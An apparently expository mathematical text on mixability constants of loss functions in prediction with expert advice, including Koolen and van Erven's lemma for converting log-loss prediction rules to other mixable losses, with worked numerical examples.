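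The second equation holds because the expected loss has its minimum at the report $q$. It ties the two derivatives together: for some function $w$, $L_0'(q) = q\,w(q)$ and $L_1'(q) = -(1-q)\,w(q)$. After substitution into the ratio for $c$, the terms with $w'$ cancel, leaving $q(1-q)\,w(q)$. Differentiating the Bayes risk twice gives $\underline{L}''(q) = -w(q)$. For log loss, the Bayes risk is the entropy and $w(q) = 1/(q(1-q))$, so

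$$\eta \;=\; \inf_{0<q<1} \frac{\underline{L}_{\log}''(q)}{\underline{L}''(q)}.$$

A loss has a smaller mixability constant when its Bayes risk curves more sharply relative to the entropy. For squared error, the Bayes risk is $q(1-q)$, whose second derivative is $-2$ everywhere. The ratio of the entropy's second derivative to this one is $1/(2q(1-q))$. The constant is the minimum of this ratio, which is 2, at $q = 1/2$.

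Hellinger loss is not proper, since the best prediction for probability $q$ is $q^2/(q^2+(1-q)^2)$. The method still applies. Mhammedi and Williamson (2018), in *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent*, proved that the Bayes risk determines the constant of losses that are not proper too, provided it is twice differentiable. Here the Bayes risk is $1 - \sqrt{q^2 + (1-q)^2}$, and the ratio of curvatures is

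$$\frac{\big(q^2 + (1-q)^2\big)^{3/2}}{q(1-q)},$$

with minimum $\sqrt 2$ at $q = 1/2$, as before. Relabelling each Hellinger prediction by the probability for which it is best turns the loss into the spherical loss, $1 - p(x)/\sqrt{p(0)^2 + p(1)^2}$. Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson computed the same ratio for spherical loss and noted that it exceeds 1, so the loss is 1-mixable. Its exact constant for two outcomes is $\sqrt 2$.

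With more than two outcomes, $p$ is a whole distribution and the Bayes risk can bend differently in different directions. Van Erven and colleagues proved that a strictly proper loss is $\eta$-mixable if and only if

$$\eta\, \underline{L}(p) - \underline{L}_{\log}(p) \quad \text{is convex in } p,$$

where $p$ ranges over distributions that give every outcome positive probability. Strictly proper means that only the true distribution minimises the expected loss. The theorem also needs the loss to be continuous, and continuously differentiable at those distributions. Convexity here means that in every direction $\eta$ times the curvature of the Bayes risk is at most the curvature of the entropy. In matrix form, with $\mathsf{H}$ for the matrix of second derivatives in the first $n-1$ probabilities, Mhammedi and Williamson write the constant as

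$$\eta \;=\; \inf_{p}\; \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}\!\big(\mathsf{H}\underline{L}_{\log}(p)^{-1}\, \mathsf{H}\underline{L}(p)\big)},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Readers who consult van Erven and colleagues' own eigenvalue formula should know that it has a slip. It inverts the matrix ratio but keeps the largest eigenvalue where the smallest belongs. Their convexity condition is correct.

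If two proper losses satisfy the theorem's conditions and are both $\eta$-mixable, any weighted average of them is also $\eta$-mixable, because a weighted average of convex functions is convex. For example, half log loss plus half squared error is 1-mixable.

The condition also allows a fair comparison between losses measured in different units. Suppose a loss is zero for a forecaster who is certain and right, and rescale it so that its largest Bayes risk is 1. The function $\eta \underline{L} - \underline{L}_{\log}$ is then zero at the corners of the probability simplex, and because it is convex, it cannot be positive inside. At the distribution where $\underline{L} = 1$, this gives $\eta \le \underline{L}_{\log} \le \ln n$ for $n$ outcomes. Rescaled log loss attains this bound, so van Erven and colleagues describe it as the most mixable loss. For two outcomes, the rescaled constants are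 0.69 for log loss, 0.50 for squared error and 0.41 for Hellinger loss. Before rescaling, squared error has a larger constant than log loss, 2 against 1, only because its values are smaller.

### Brier loss and softmax cross-entropy

The Brier loss extends squared error to forecasts over $n$ outcomes:

$$\ell(p, x) = \sum_{y} \big(p(y) - \mathbb{1}[y = x]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y=x]$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Its mixability constant is 1, whatever $n$ is. Vovk and Zhdanov (2009), in *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game*, first proved this by computing the curvature of the exponentiated surface, and van Erven and colleagues gave a shorter proof by induction on $n$.

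The convexity condition also gives it directly. The Bayes risk is $1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$. If $p$ moves in a direction $v$, whose entries must sum to zero, the condition is

$$2\eta \sum_y v(y)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{v(y)^2}{p(y)}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at least $\big(\sum_y |v(y)|\big)^2$. Let $h$ be the sum of the positive entries of $v$. The negative entries sum to $-h$, so this square equals $4h^2$. The sum $\sum_y v(y)^2$ is at most $h^2 + h^2 = 2h^2$, so the condition holds for $\eta = 1$. It fails for any larger $\eta$ when $p$ is close to an even split between two outcomes and $v$ moves probability from one to the other.

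To find a prediction, the learner computes the mix loss $m(x)$ for each outcome with $\eta = 1$, solves

$$\sum_x \max\big(s - m(x),\, 0\big) = 2$$

for the number $s$, and predicts $p(x) = \frac12 \max(s - m(x), 0)$. The loss under outcome $x$ is $1 + \sum_y p(y)^2 - 2p(x)$. For every outcome with positive probability it equals $m(x)$ plus the same constant, $1 + \sum_y p(y)^2 - s$, and for the remaining outcomes it is no higher than that. Vovk and Zhdanov proved that this choice beats the mix losses by the largest possible common margin. With two outcomes the rule reduces to the one for squared error. As there, the weights need not sum to one, because adding a constant to every $m(x)$ shifts $s$ by the same amount.

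Suppose two equally weighted forecasters give a football match probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for a home win, a draw and an away win. The mix losses for the three results are 0.490, 1.116 and 0.690, which gives $s = 1.432$ and the forecast (0.471, 0.158, 0.371). Whatever the result, the learner's loss is 0.047 below the mix loss. The plain average of the two forecasts would be (0.45, 0.20, 0.35).

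The rule can assign zero probability to an outcome even if every expert thinks it possible. If the forecasts are (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.96, 0.02), again with equal weights, the mix losses are 0.554, 0.554 and 1.882. Solving with all three outcomes gives $s = 1.663$, which is below the third mix loss, so the learner predicts $(\frac12, \frac12, 0)$. If the third outcome occurs, the Brier loss of this forecast is 1.5, which is below the mix loss of 1.882, but its log loss would be infinite.

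Many classifiers give each class $x$ a real-valued score $z(x)$ instead of a probability. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities, $p(x) = e^{z(x)} / \sum_y e^{z(y)}$, and softmax cross-entropy is the log loss of the result. With two classes, this is the logistic loss from the previous section. The constant is again 1 for any number of classes. Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but the learner doesn't need one, because an average of positive distributions is positive. The learner's scores are $z(x) = \ln \sum_e p(e)\, p^e(x)$.

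### Outcomes anywhere in an interval

Squared error is also a common score for numbers such as temperatures, where the outcome can fall anywhere between two limits $A$ and $B$. These extra outcomes do not lower the constant. The mixability inequality for outcome $x$ can be written as

$$\sum_e p(e)\, \exp\!\Big(\eta\big[(a-x)^2 - (a^e - x)^2\big]\Big) \;\le\; 1.$$

The $x^2$ terms cancel, so each exponent is linear in $x$ and the left-hand side is convex in $x$. A convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint, so if the inequality holds at $x = A$ and $x = B$, it holds everywhere between them. Haussler and colleagues used this argument for squared error and also for log loss with fractional outcomes, where the loss is the relative entropy between the outcome and the forecast.

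By the same rescaling as for the temperature forecasts in the previous section, the constant is $2/(B-A)^2$. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Integral Mixability*, state the substitution function explicitly. In terms of the mix losses at the two ends, it is

$$a \;=\; \frac{A+B}{2} + \frac{m(A) - m(B)}{2(B-A)}.$$

The learner must know the limits in advance, but they may change from round to round. If the forecasts and outcome of round $t$ lie in a known interval of length $r_t$, Haussler and colleagues obtain a regret of at most $\frac12 \ln N$ for the rescaled loss $(a-x)^2/r_t^2$. If the outcome can be any real number, no positive $\eta$ works, because the largest $\eta$ that works for an interval $[A,B]$ is $2/(B-A)^2$, which shrinks to zero as the interval grows.

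### Forecasts of a whole distribution

A weather service may forecast a distribution for tomorrow's temperature instead of a single number. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is a common loss for such forecasts. Let $F(u)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $u$. For an outcome $x$ between $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_A^B \big(F(u) - \mathbb{1}[u \ge x]\big)^2\, du.$$

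For each threshold $u$, the forecast gives a probability that the outcome is at most $u$. The CRPS integrates the squared error of this probability over all thresholds.

V'yugin and Trunov (2019), in *Online Learning with Continuous Ranked Probability Score*, proved that the CRPS is $\frac{2}{B-A}$-mixable by approximating the distributions on a finer and finer grid. Korotin and colleagues derived the result from a general theorem that if a loss is $\eta$-mixable for single predictions, its average over many predictions made together is also $\eta$-mixable. The learner applies the substitution function separately at each position, so its average loss is at most the average of the mix losses at those positions. The mix loss is a concave function of the experts' losses, so by Jensen's inequality this average is at most the mix loss of the experts' average losses. For the CRPS, the average over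 thresholds is 2-mixable, and multiplying it by the length $B - A$ to get the integral divides the constant by $B - A$.

The constant cannot be larger. When the experts put all their probability on the endpoints $A$ and $B$, each expert's $F$ is flat between them. If the outcome is also $A$ or $B$, the learner can choose a flat $F$ too without increasing its loss, which is then squared error with two outcomes, multiplied by $B - A$.

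The learner's combined forecast uses the squared-error formula at every threshold:

$$F(u) = \frac12 - \frac14 \ln \frac{\sum_e p(e)\, e^{-2 F^e(u)^2}}{\sum_e p(e)\, e^{-2 (1 - F^e(u))^2}}.$$

This is a valid distribution function because it rises whenever the experts' values rise, and is 0 when they are all 0 and 1 when they are all 1. A plain mixture of the experts' distributions is easier to compute, but the constant in its guarantee is four times smaller, at $\frac{1}{2(B-A)}$.

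An expert may forecast a single temperature with certainty. The CRPS of such a forecast is its absolute error, and absolute loss is not mixable. The learner still gets a constant regret bound against these experts because it may answer with a distribution. Suppose one expert with weight 0.9 predicts 10 degrees and another with weight 0.1 predicts 20 degrees. Between the two temperatures the formula gives $F(u) = 0.854$, so the learner puts 85.4% of its probability on 10 degrees and the rest on 20. With ten experts and a range of 40 degrees, the learner's total CRPS exceeds the best expert's by at most $20 \ln 10$, about 46 degrees, over any number of days.

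### Table of constants

The mixability constant depends on the exact formula of the loss, including its scale. This often causes confusion with the Brier loss for two outcomes, which adds the squared errors on both probabilities. It is therefore twice the squared error on one of them and has half the constant, but some authors use the name for the single squared error.

| Loss | Formula and scaling | $\eta$ | Regret bound |
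|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, any number of outcomes | $-\ln p(x)$ | $1$ | $\ln N$ |
| Log loss in bits | $-\log_2 p(x)$ | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ | $\log_2 N$ |
| Softmax cross-entropy | $-\ln p(x)$, with $p$ computed from scores | $1$ | $\ln N$ |
| Squared error, outcomes 0 and 1 | $(a-x)^2$, $a$ in $[0,1]$ | $2$ | $\frac12 \ln N$ |
| Squared error on an interval | $(a-x)^2$, $a$ and $x$ in $[A,B]$ | $2/(B-A)^2$ | $\frac{(B-A)^2}{2} \ln N$ |
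| Brier loss, two or more outcomes | $\sum_y (p(y) - \mathbb{1}[y=x])^2$ | $1$ | $\ln N$ |
| Hellinger loss, two outcomes | $1-\sqrt{p(x)}$ | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ | $0.71 \ln N$ |
| Spherical loss, two outcomes | $1 - p(x)/\sqrt{p(0)^2+p(1)^2}$ | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ | $0.71 \ln N$ |
| CRPS on an interval | $\int_A^B (F(u) - \mathbb{1}[u \ge x])^2\, du$ | $2/(B-A)$ | $\frac{B-A}{2} \ln N$ |

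## Turning a log-loss prediction rule into a rule for another loss

A substitution function turns mixing weights into a prediction, but a separate algorithm has to produce the weights. Many algorithms for log loss already do this, each with its own bound on the total loss. One way to use them for squared error or Brier loss is to adapt each proof. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) does this for exponential weights. The log-loss proof works for any mixable loss, with an inequality in place of one equality.

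Koolen and van Erven adapt a whole class of log-loss algorithms at once. They keep each algorithm as it is, change its inputs and how its output weights are used, and prove that its bound carries over. They say that earlier authors usually built an algorithm for general mixable losses and then pointed out its probabilistic meaning under log loss. Starting from log loss let Koolen and van Erven use conditional probabilities and hidden Markov models without reproving the standard results in a more general setting.

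### The construction

The learner needs a log-loss rule, a loss $\ell$ that is $\eta$-mixable, and a substitution function for that loss. Round $t$ then goes as follows:

1. For each expert $e$ and each past round $s$, the learner multiplies the loss $\ell(a_s^e, x_s)$ by $\eta$ and reports the result to the log-loss rule as if it were the expert's log loss.
2. The log-loss rule returns mixing weights $w_t(1), \dots, w_t(N)$.
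3. The learner passes these weights and the experts' real predictions $a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N$ to the substitution function, and announces the prediction $a_t$ that comes back.
4. The outcome $x_t$ appears, and the learner works out the losses to report next time.

The log-loss rule receives only losses, never real predictions, and the substitution function needs nothing from earlier rounds except the weights. Koolen and van Erven describe this as lying to the log-loss rule, which gets fake inputs and whose outputs go elsewhere. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) describes it as preprocessing the input and post-processing the output.

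The factor $\eta$ comes from the mixability inequality. Multiplying both sides by $\eta$ gives

$$\eta\,\ell(a, x) \;\le\; -\ln \sum_e p(e)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell(a^e, x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the log loss of a mixture in which expert $e$ assigned probability $e^{-\eta\,\ell(a^e,x)}$ to the outcome. That expert's log loss is $\eta\,\ell(a^e,x)$, the number the learner reports in step 1.

If $\ell$ is log loss and $\eta = 1$, the construction returns the original rule. For log loss in bits, with $\eta = \ln 2$, step 1 just converts bits back to natural units.

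The factor in step 1 can be smaller than the $\eta$ used in the substitution function. The mix loss never rises as $\eta$ grows, so the guarantee then holds with the smaller factor in place of $\eta$. If the factor is larger than $\eta$, the learner's loss may exceed the mix loss.

### Three rounds with squared error

This example uses squared error with outcomes 0 and 1, $\eta = 2$, and the Bayesian mixture with equal prior weights as the log-loss rule. Expert A predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Expert B predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The outcomes are 1, 1 and 0.

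In round 1 there are no past losses to report, so the log-loss rule returns the prior weights, $1/2$ each. The substitution function needs the mix loss for each outcome:

$$m(0) = -\tfrac12 \ln\!\Big(\tfrac12 e^{-2(0.9)^2} + \tfrac12 e^{-2(0.4)^2}\Big) = 0.386,$$

$$m(1) = -\tfrac12 \ln\!\Big(\tfrac12 e^{-2(0.1)^2} + \tfrac12 e^{-2(0.6)^2}\Big) = 0.155.$$

The formula from the previous sections then gives the forecast

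$$a_1 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(m(0) - m(1)\big) = 0.616.$$

The outcome is 1, so the learner's loss is 0.148, just below the mix loss of 0.155. If the outcome had been 0, the learner's loss would have been 0.379, below the mix loss of 0.386 by the same margin.

Expert A's loss is 0.01 and B's is 0.36, so the learner reports log losses of 0.02 and 0.72. The Bayesian mixture multiplies A's weight by $e^{-0.02} = 0.980$ and B's by $e^{-0.72} = 0.487$. After rescaling, A has weight 0.668 and B has 0.332. The other two rounds work the same way.

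| Round | Weights of A, B | $m(0)$ | $m(1)$ | Forecast | Outcome | Learner's loss | Mix loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.155 | 0.616 | 1 | 0.1478 | 0.1550 |
| 2 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0.475 | 0.100 | 0.687 | 1 | 0.0979 | 0.1004 |
| 3 | 0.754, 0.246 | 0.144 | 0.387 | 0.379 | 0 | 0.1435 | 0.1442 |

The learner's total loss is 0.389, compared with 0.14 for A and 0.97 for B. After round 3, A's weight is 0.840.

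The learner has little freedom in choosing these forecasts. In round 1, any number from 0.606 to 0.621 would satisfy the mixability inequality for both outcomes, and in round 3 only numbers from 0.3783 to 0.3797 would. The weighted averages of the experts' predictions are 0.650, 0.700 and 0.374, all outside the allowed ranges. Forecasting these averages would have given a lower total loss on this sequence, 0.352, but the proof below requires the inequality to hold for both outcomes. If the first outcome had been 0, forecasting the average would have given a loss of 0.4225 in that round, above the mix loss of 0.386.

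### The conditions on the log-loss rule

The construction works for log-loss rules that meet two conditions:

- **Mixture condition.** The rule predicts with a mixture of the experts' forecasts. In round $t$ it chooses weights $w_t(e)$ and announces $p_t(x) = \sum_e w_t(e)\, p_t^e(x)$.
- **Past-loss condition.** The weights $w_t(e)$ depend only on the past outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ and on the log losses $-\ln p_s^e(x_s)$ that the experts suffered on them.

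Without the mixture condition, step 2 has no weights to return. For example, a rule might multiply the experts' forecasts together and rescale the result to sum to one. With three or more outcomes, this distribution is generally not a mixture of the forecasts, so there are no weights for the substitution function to use.

The past-loss condition excludes any rule whose weights depend on the experts' current forecasts, such as a rule that favours the most confident expert. It also excludes rules that use the probabilities experts gave to outcomes that did not occur. The Bayesian mixture meets both conditions, because its weight for expert $e$ is proportional to the prior weight times $\exp(-\text{past log loss})$. Koolen and de Rooij observe that the weights in all their prediction algorithms also depend only on the experts' losses.

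The bound must also hold for every sequence of outcomes and all expert forecasts, and it may depend on the experts only through their log losses on the outcomes that occurred. For instance, a bound that involved the entropy of the experts' forecasts would have no counterpart for experts who predict single numbers.

### The lemma and its proof

Write $\ell_t^e = \ell(a_t^e, x_t)$ for the loss of expert $e$ in round $t$.

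**Lemma (Koolen and van Erven).** Suppose a log-loss rule meets the mixture condition and the past-loss condition, and for some function $f$ its total log loss satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p_t(x_t) \;\le\; f\big(\text{outcomes},\ \text{experts' log losses}\big)$$

for all outcomes and all expert forecasts. Let $\ell$ be a non-negative $\eta$-mixable loss with at least two possible outcomes. Then the converted rule satisfies

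$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(a_t, x_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\eta}\, f\big(\text{outcomes},\ \eta \times \text{experts' losses}\big)$$

for all outcomes and all expert predictions.

The function $f$ takes the whole table of losses, one for each expert and round, so we can use it to compare the learner with the best single expert, a sequence of experts, or anything else calculated from the table. For the Bayesian mixture with equal weights, $f$ is the smallest total log loss of any expert plus $\ln N$.

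*Proof.* After the game under loss $\ell$ ends, all the outcomes, expert predictions, weights and forecasts are known. We use them to construct an imaginary log-loss game with the same outcomes.

*Step 1: the imaginary experts.* In round $t$ of the imaginary game, expert $e$ forecasts with a distribution $q_t^e$ that gives the actual outcome the probability

$$q_t^e(x_t) = e^{-\eta\, \ell_t^e}.$$

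This number lies between 0 and 1 because $\eta$ is positive and the loss is non-negative. There are at least two outcomes, so the remaining probability, $1 - e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e}$, can be split among the others in any way. The log loss of imaginary expert $e$ is $-\ln q_t^e(x_t) = \eta\,\ell_t^e$.

*Step 2: the weights are the same in both games.* When the log-loss rule plays the imaginary game, the experts' past log losses are $\eta\,\ell_s^e$ for $s < t$. The learner reported exactly these numbers in the real game, and the outcomes are the same too. By the past-loss condition the rule returns the same weights $w_t(e)$ in both games. By the mixture condition, its log loss in round $t$ of the imaginary game is

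$$-\ln \sum_e w_t(e)\, q_t^e(x_t) \;=\; -\ln \sum_e w_t(e)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e}.$$

*Step 3: the log-loss bound.* The bound holds for all expert forecasts, so it holds for the imaginary ones:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln \sum_e w_t(e)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e} \;\le\; f\big(\text{outcomes},\ \eta \times \text{experts' losses}\big).$$

*Step 4: mixability.* In the real game, the learner computed $a_t$ from the weights $w_t(e)$ with the substitution function. The mixability inequality holds for every outcome, so it holds for the one that occurred:

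$$\eta\,\ell(a_t, x_t) \;\le\; -\ln \sum_e w_t(e)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e}.$$

Add these inequalities over all rounds, apply the bound from step 3 to the right-hand side, and divide by $\eta$. ∎

The conversion also works when losses are infinite. An expert with infinite loss corresponds to an imaginary expert who gave the outcome probability zero. If every expert with positive weight has infinite loss in the same round, the imaginary log loss is infinite, so the inequality in step 4 holds whatever the learner predicts.

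Many log-loss bounds come from lower bounds on the probability of the whole sequence. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010) derives all its bounds this way and leaves the extension to mixable losses to Vovk's methods. With the lemma, we can convert such a lower bound into a bound for a mixable loss by replacing the probability that expert $e$ gave to each outcome with $e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e}$, taking minus the logarithm of the whole expression and dividing by $\eta$.

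### The imaginary game behind the example

The three rounds with squared error correspond to the following imaginary game. The probabilities are those given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Round | Expert A | Expert B | Mixture | Log loss of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.487 | 0.733 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.923 | 0.607 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 0.835 | 0.487 | 0.750 | 0.288 |

Each log loss is twice the mix loss in the earlier table. The mixture's total log loss is 0.799, and imaginary expert A's is $2 \times 0.14 = 0.28$. The log-loss theorem bounds the mixture's total by $0.28 + \ln 2 = 0.973$. Dividing this bound by $\eta = 2$ gives the lemma's bound of 0.487 on the learner's total squared error. The learner's actual total is 0.389.

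Most of the gap comes from the log-loss bound, which leaves out expert B's contribution to the mixture. Half of 0.799 is 0.400, so this omission accounts for 0.087 of the gap. The remaining 0.010 is how far the learner's loss fell below the mix loss.

Vovk had already used a comparable device to analyse the Bayesian case. He imagines a learner who may announce a pseudoprediction, so that its loss in each round is the mix loss itself. Its total loss then equals the mix loss of the experts' total losses. For the example, this is

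$$-\tfrac12 \ln\!\big(\tfrac12 e^{-2 \times 0.14} + \tfrac12 e^{-2 \times 0.97}\big) = 0.400,$$

the same as adding up the three rounds. Koolen and van Erven give the log-loss rule a similar role to Vovk's imaginary learner, and their lemma covers rules other than the Bayesian mixture.

### Why the weights cannot use the current forecasts

The imaginary forecasts can be defined only once the outcome is known. In round 1, expert A predicted 0.9. If the outcome is 1, the imaginary expert must have given it probability $e^{-0.02} = 0.980$. If the outcome is 0, the imaginary expert must have given it probability $e^{-1.62} = 0.198$. These probabilities add up to 1.178, so they can't both come from the same distribution. Expert B's two numbers, 0.487 and 0.726, add up to 1.213. The sum exceeds 1 for every prediction under squared error with $\eta = 2$, because the curve of exponentiated losses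 lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints, and the coordinates of each point on that line add up to $1 + e^{-2} = 1.135$.

A real log-loss forecaster would have to commit to a distribution before seeing the outcome. The proof instead sets up the imaginary game after the outcome is known and chooses only the distribution that fits it. This is valid because the past-loss condition guarantees that the weights for round $t$ would have been the same under either choice.

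Suppose a log-loss rule instead weighted each expert in proportion to the probability it currently gives to outcome 1. If the outcome is 1, the imaginary forecasts for outcome 1 are 0.980 and 0.487, so A's weight should be 0.668. If the outcome is 0, those forecasts are 0.802 and 0.274, so A's weight should be 0.745. The learner has to predict before the outcome shows which weight is correct, so step 2 of the proof fails.

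The past-loss condition is slightly stricter than the proof requires. After each round, the learner can complete each imaginary forecast by a fixed recipe, such as giving all the remaining probability to one other outcome. The proof still works if the rule's weights also depend on complete forecasts from past rounds, because the rule can use these invented forecasts. The weights still cannot depend on the current round's forecasts. They may also depend on outside information that is the same in both games, such as the date, if the log-loss bound allows for it.

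### Relaxing the other assumptions

The lemma requires at least two possible outcomes because it would be false with only one. In that case, every forecast gives the outcome probability one and has zero log loss, so $f = 0$ is a valid log-loss bound. The lemma would then guarantee the learner zero loss under every mixable loss, including one that equals 1 for every prediction. There is no upper limit on the number of outcomes. If the outcome can be any number in an interval, an imaginary forecast can place all its probability on two points of the interval.

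The log-loss bound also doesn't have to hold for all forecasts, because the proof applies it only to the imaginary experts. Under squared error with $\eta = 2$, the real experts' losses are at most 1, so the imaginary experts' log losses are at most 2. A bound proved only for experts whose log loss never exceeds 2 would still carry over to squared error. But the bound might not carry over if its proof assumes that experts never give an outcome probability one, because a real expert with zero loss becomes an imaginary expert who did.

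A negative loss would make $e^{-\eta\,\ell}$ larger than one, so it could not be a probability. If the losses are never below $-c$, the learner can add $c$ to all of them. Adding $c$ raises both sides of the mixability inequality by $c$, so the loss stays $\eta$-mixable, and the regret does not change.

*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) avoids the difficulty by leaving out the forecasts. In each round, the learner announces a list of weights $u_t$, the opponent then announces any list of losses, positive or negative, and the learner's loss is $-\ln \sum_e u_t(e)\, e^{-\text{loss of } e}$. This game meets both conditions of the lemma because the learner announces only weights and does so before seeing that round's losses. A bound proved in this game needs no imaginary experts, and converting it takes only steps 3 and 4.

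In investment, for example, losses can be negative. Koolen and de Rooij replace the probability an expert gave to the outcome with the factor by which a stock multiplied the money invested in it. If a stock rises by 20%, the factor is 1.2 and the log loss is $-0.18$. The algorithms still work because Bayes' rule rescales the weights to sum to one.

### Parts of the game, absent experts and changing losses

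The lemma bounds the total loss over all rounds, but the inequality in step 4 holds in each round separately, so we can sum it over any interval of rounds. Adamskiy and colleagues use this to bound what they call adaptive regret, the learner's loss on an interval minus the loss of the best expert on that interval. If a rule in their protocol guarantees adaptive regret of at most $\varphi(t_1, t_2)$ on rounds $t_1$ to $t_2$, the converted rule guarantees at most $\varphi(t_1, t_2)/\eta$.

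Their argument transfers only upper bounds. They note that lower bounds for mixable losses are much harder to obtain. A learner's real loss can be smaller than the mix loss, as it was in all three rounds of the example, so an opponent who forces a large mix loss does not necessarily force a large real loss.

Experts may also join late or skip rounds. V'yugin and Trunov (2023), in *Prediction of Locally Stationary Data Using Expert Advice*, study a learner that fits a new regression model to recent data in every round and adds it to the pool of experts. The log-loss rule expects a loss from every expert in every round, including rounds before the expert existed. V'yugin and Trunov use a device from Chernov and Vovk and pretend that an absent expert makes the same prediction as the learner. This sounds circular, because the learner's prediction depends on the experts' predictions. Let $S$ be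 the set of experts present in round $t$ and $W$ their combined weight, which must be positive. The mixability inequality, in exponential form, becomes

$$e^{-\eta\,\ell(a_t, x)} \;\ge\; \sum_{e \in S} w_t(e)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell(a_t^e, x)} \;+\; (1 - W)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell(a_t, x)}.$$

Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing by $W$ leaves

$$e^{-\eta\,\ell(a_t, x)} \;\ge\; \sum_{e \in S} \frac{w_t(e)}{W}\, e^{-\eta\,\ell(a_t^e, x)}.$$

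This is the ordinary mixability inequality for the experts present, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. The learner applies the substitution function to only those experts. After the outcome, it reports its own loss, multiplied by $\eta$, for each absent expert.

If the log-loss rule is the Bayesian mixture, the lemma implies that the learner's total loss is at most expert $e$'s total loss plus $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{w(e)}$, where $w(e)$ is $e$'s prior weight. Both totals include the same losses for the rounds that $e$ missed. If these losses are finite, they cancel, so the learner's loss over the rounds in which $e$ took part exceeds $e$'s loss over those rounds by at most $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{w(e)}$.

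The construction also works for an infinite set of experts. Zhang and colleagues start with a Gaussian distribution over a continuous space of predictors instead of a finite list of weights, and choose each prediction to satisfy the corresponding mixability inequality.

The loss function itself may change from round to round. If each round's loss is mixable with the same $\eta$, the proof needs no alteration, because it applies mixability one round at a time. If round $t$ has its own constant $\eta_t$, the learner can report $\eta_t$ times each expert's loss, and the same steps give

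$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, \ell_t(a_t, x_t) \;\le\; f\big(\text{outcomes},\ \eta_t \times \text{experts' losses}\big),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss function of round $t$. This bounds a weighted total, in which rounds with a larger constant count for more. With the Bayesian mixture, the inequality gives the regret bound stated earlier for squared error on intervals whose length changes from round to round.

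For the unweighted total, a learner can use the smallest of the constants in every round if it knows that constant in advance. *Scale-free Unconstrained Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2022) instead analyses exponential weights with an $\eta$ that may decrease from round to round and a separate substitution function for each round.

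## The bound on total loss and its factor of 1/η

The lemma turns a log-loss bound $f(\text{outcomes}, \text{losses})$ into $\frac{1}{\eta} f(\text{outcomes}, \eta \times \text{losses})$ for an $\eta$-mixable loss. The effect on a bound depends on how each of its terms grows with the losses. $L^*$ is the best expert's total loss, measured in log loss in the first column and in the new loss in the others.

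| Log-loss bound | Converted bound | With $\eta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L^* + \ln N$ | $L^* + \frac{1}{\eta}\ln N$ | $L^* + 0.5 \ln N$ |
| $c L^* + d$ | $c L^* + \frac{1}{\eta}\, d$ | $c L^* + 0.5\, d$ |
| $L^* + \sqrt{L^* \ln N}$ | $L^* + \sqrt{L^* \ln N / \eta}$ | $L^* + 0.71 \sqrt{L^* \ln N}$ |
| $L^* + \sqrt{T \ln N}$ | $L^* + \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{T \ln N}$ | $L^* + 0.5 \sqrt{T \ln N}$ |

The conversion multiplies the experts' losses by $\eta$ before applying the log-loss bound, then divides the whole bound by $\eta$. These two steps cancel for the comparison term $L^*$ and any multiple of it. The term $\ln N$ doesn't depend on the losses, so it is only divided by $\eta$. A term proportional to the square root of the losses is multiplied by $\sqrt{\eta}$ and then divided by $\eta$, so it ends up divided by $\sqrt{\eta}$. In general, a term that grows like the $k$-th power of the losses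 ends up multiplied by $\eta^{k-1}$. The same rule covers comparisons with a sequence of experts, where the term for specifying the sequence is divided by $\eta$.

We can check a converted bound by changing the units of loss. If the units are half as large, every loss doubles and $\eta$ halves, so each term of the bound doubles too, including $\sqrt{L^* \ln N/\eta}$.

Square-root bounds usually come from a rule with a parameter that the learner must set. Suppose a log-loss rule guarantees a total loss of at most $L^* + \varepsilon L^* + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln N$ for any $\varepsilon$ the learner picks. The best choice is $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln N / L^*}$, which limits the extra loss to $2\sqrt{L^* \ln N}$. After conversion, the rule receives losses multiplied by $\eta$, so the best choice becomes $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln N/(\eta L^*)}$. A learner who estimates $L^*$ in the original units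 and forgets the $\eta$ still gets a valid but weaker bound.

### Setting η too low or too high

Suppose expert A always predicts 0, expert B always predicts 1, and the loss is squared error, whose mixability constant is 2. The learner runs the converted Bayesian mixture with equal starting weights. It uses the same $\eta$ both to scale the losses and to compute its prediction with the earlier formula for squared error.

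| $\eta$ | Guaranteed regret | Regret after 1,000 rounds, outcomes 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Regret if every outcome is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | −118.0 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | −29.5 | 0.28 |
| 3 | none | +16.5 | 0.26 |

A low $\eta$ makes the weights change slowly. This increases the learner's loss when one expert is clearly better, and the bound $(\ln N)/\eta$ doubles each time $\eta$ halves. Slow weights help when the best expert keeps changing.

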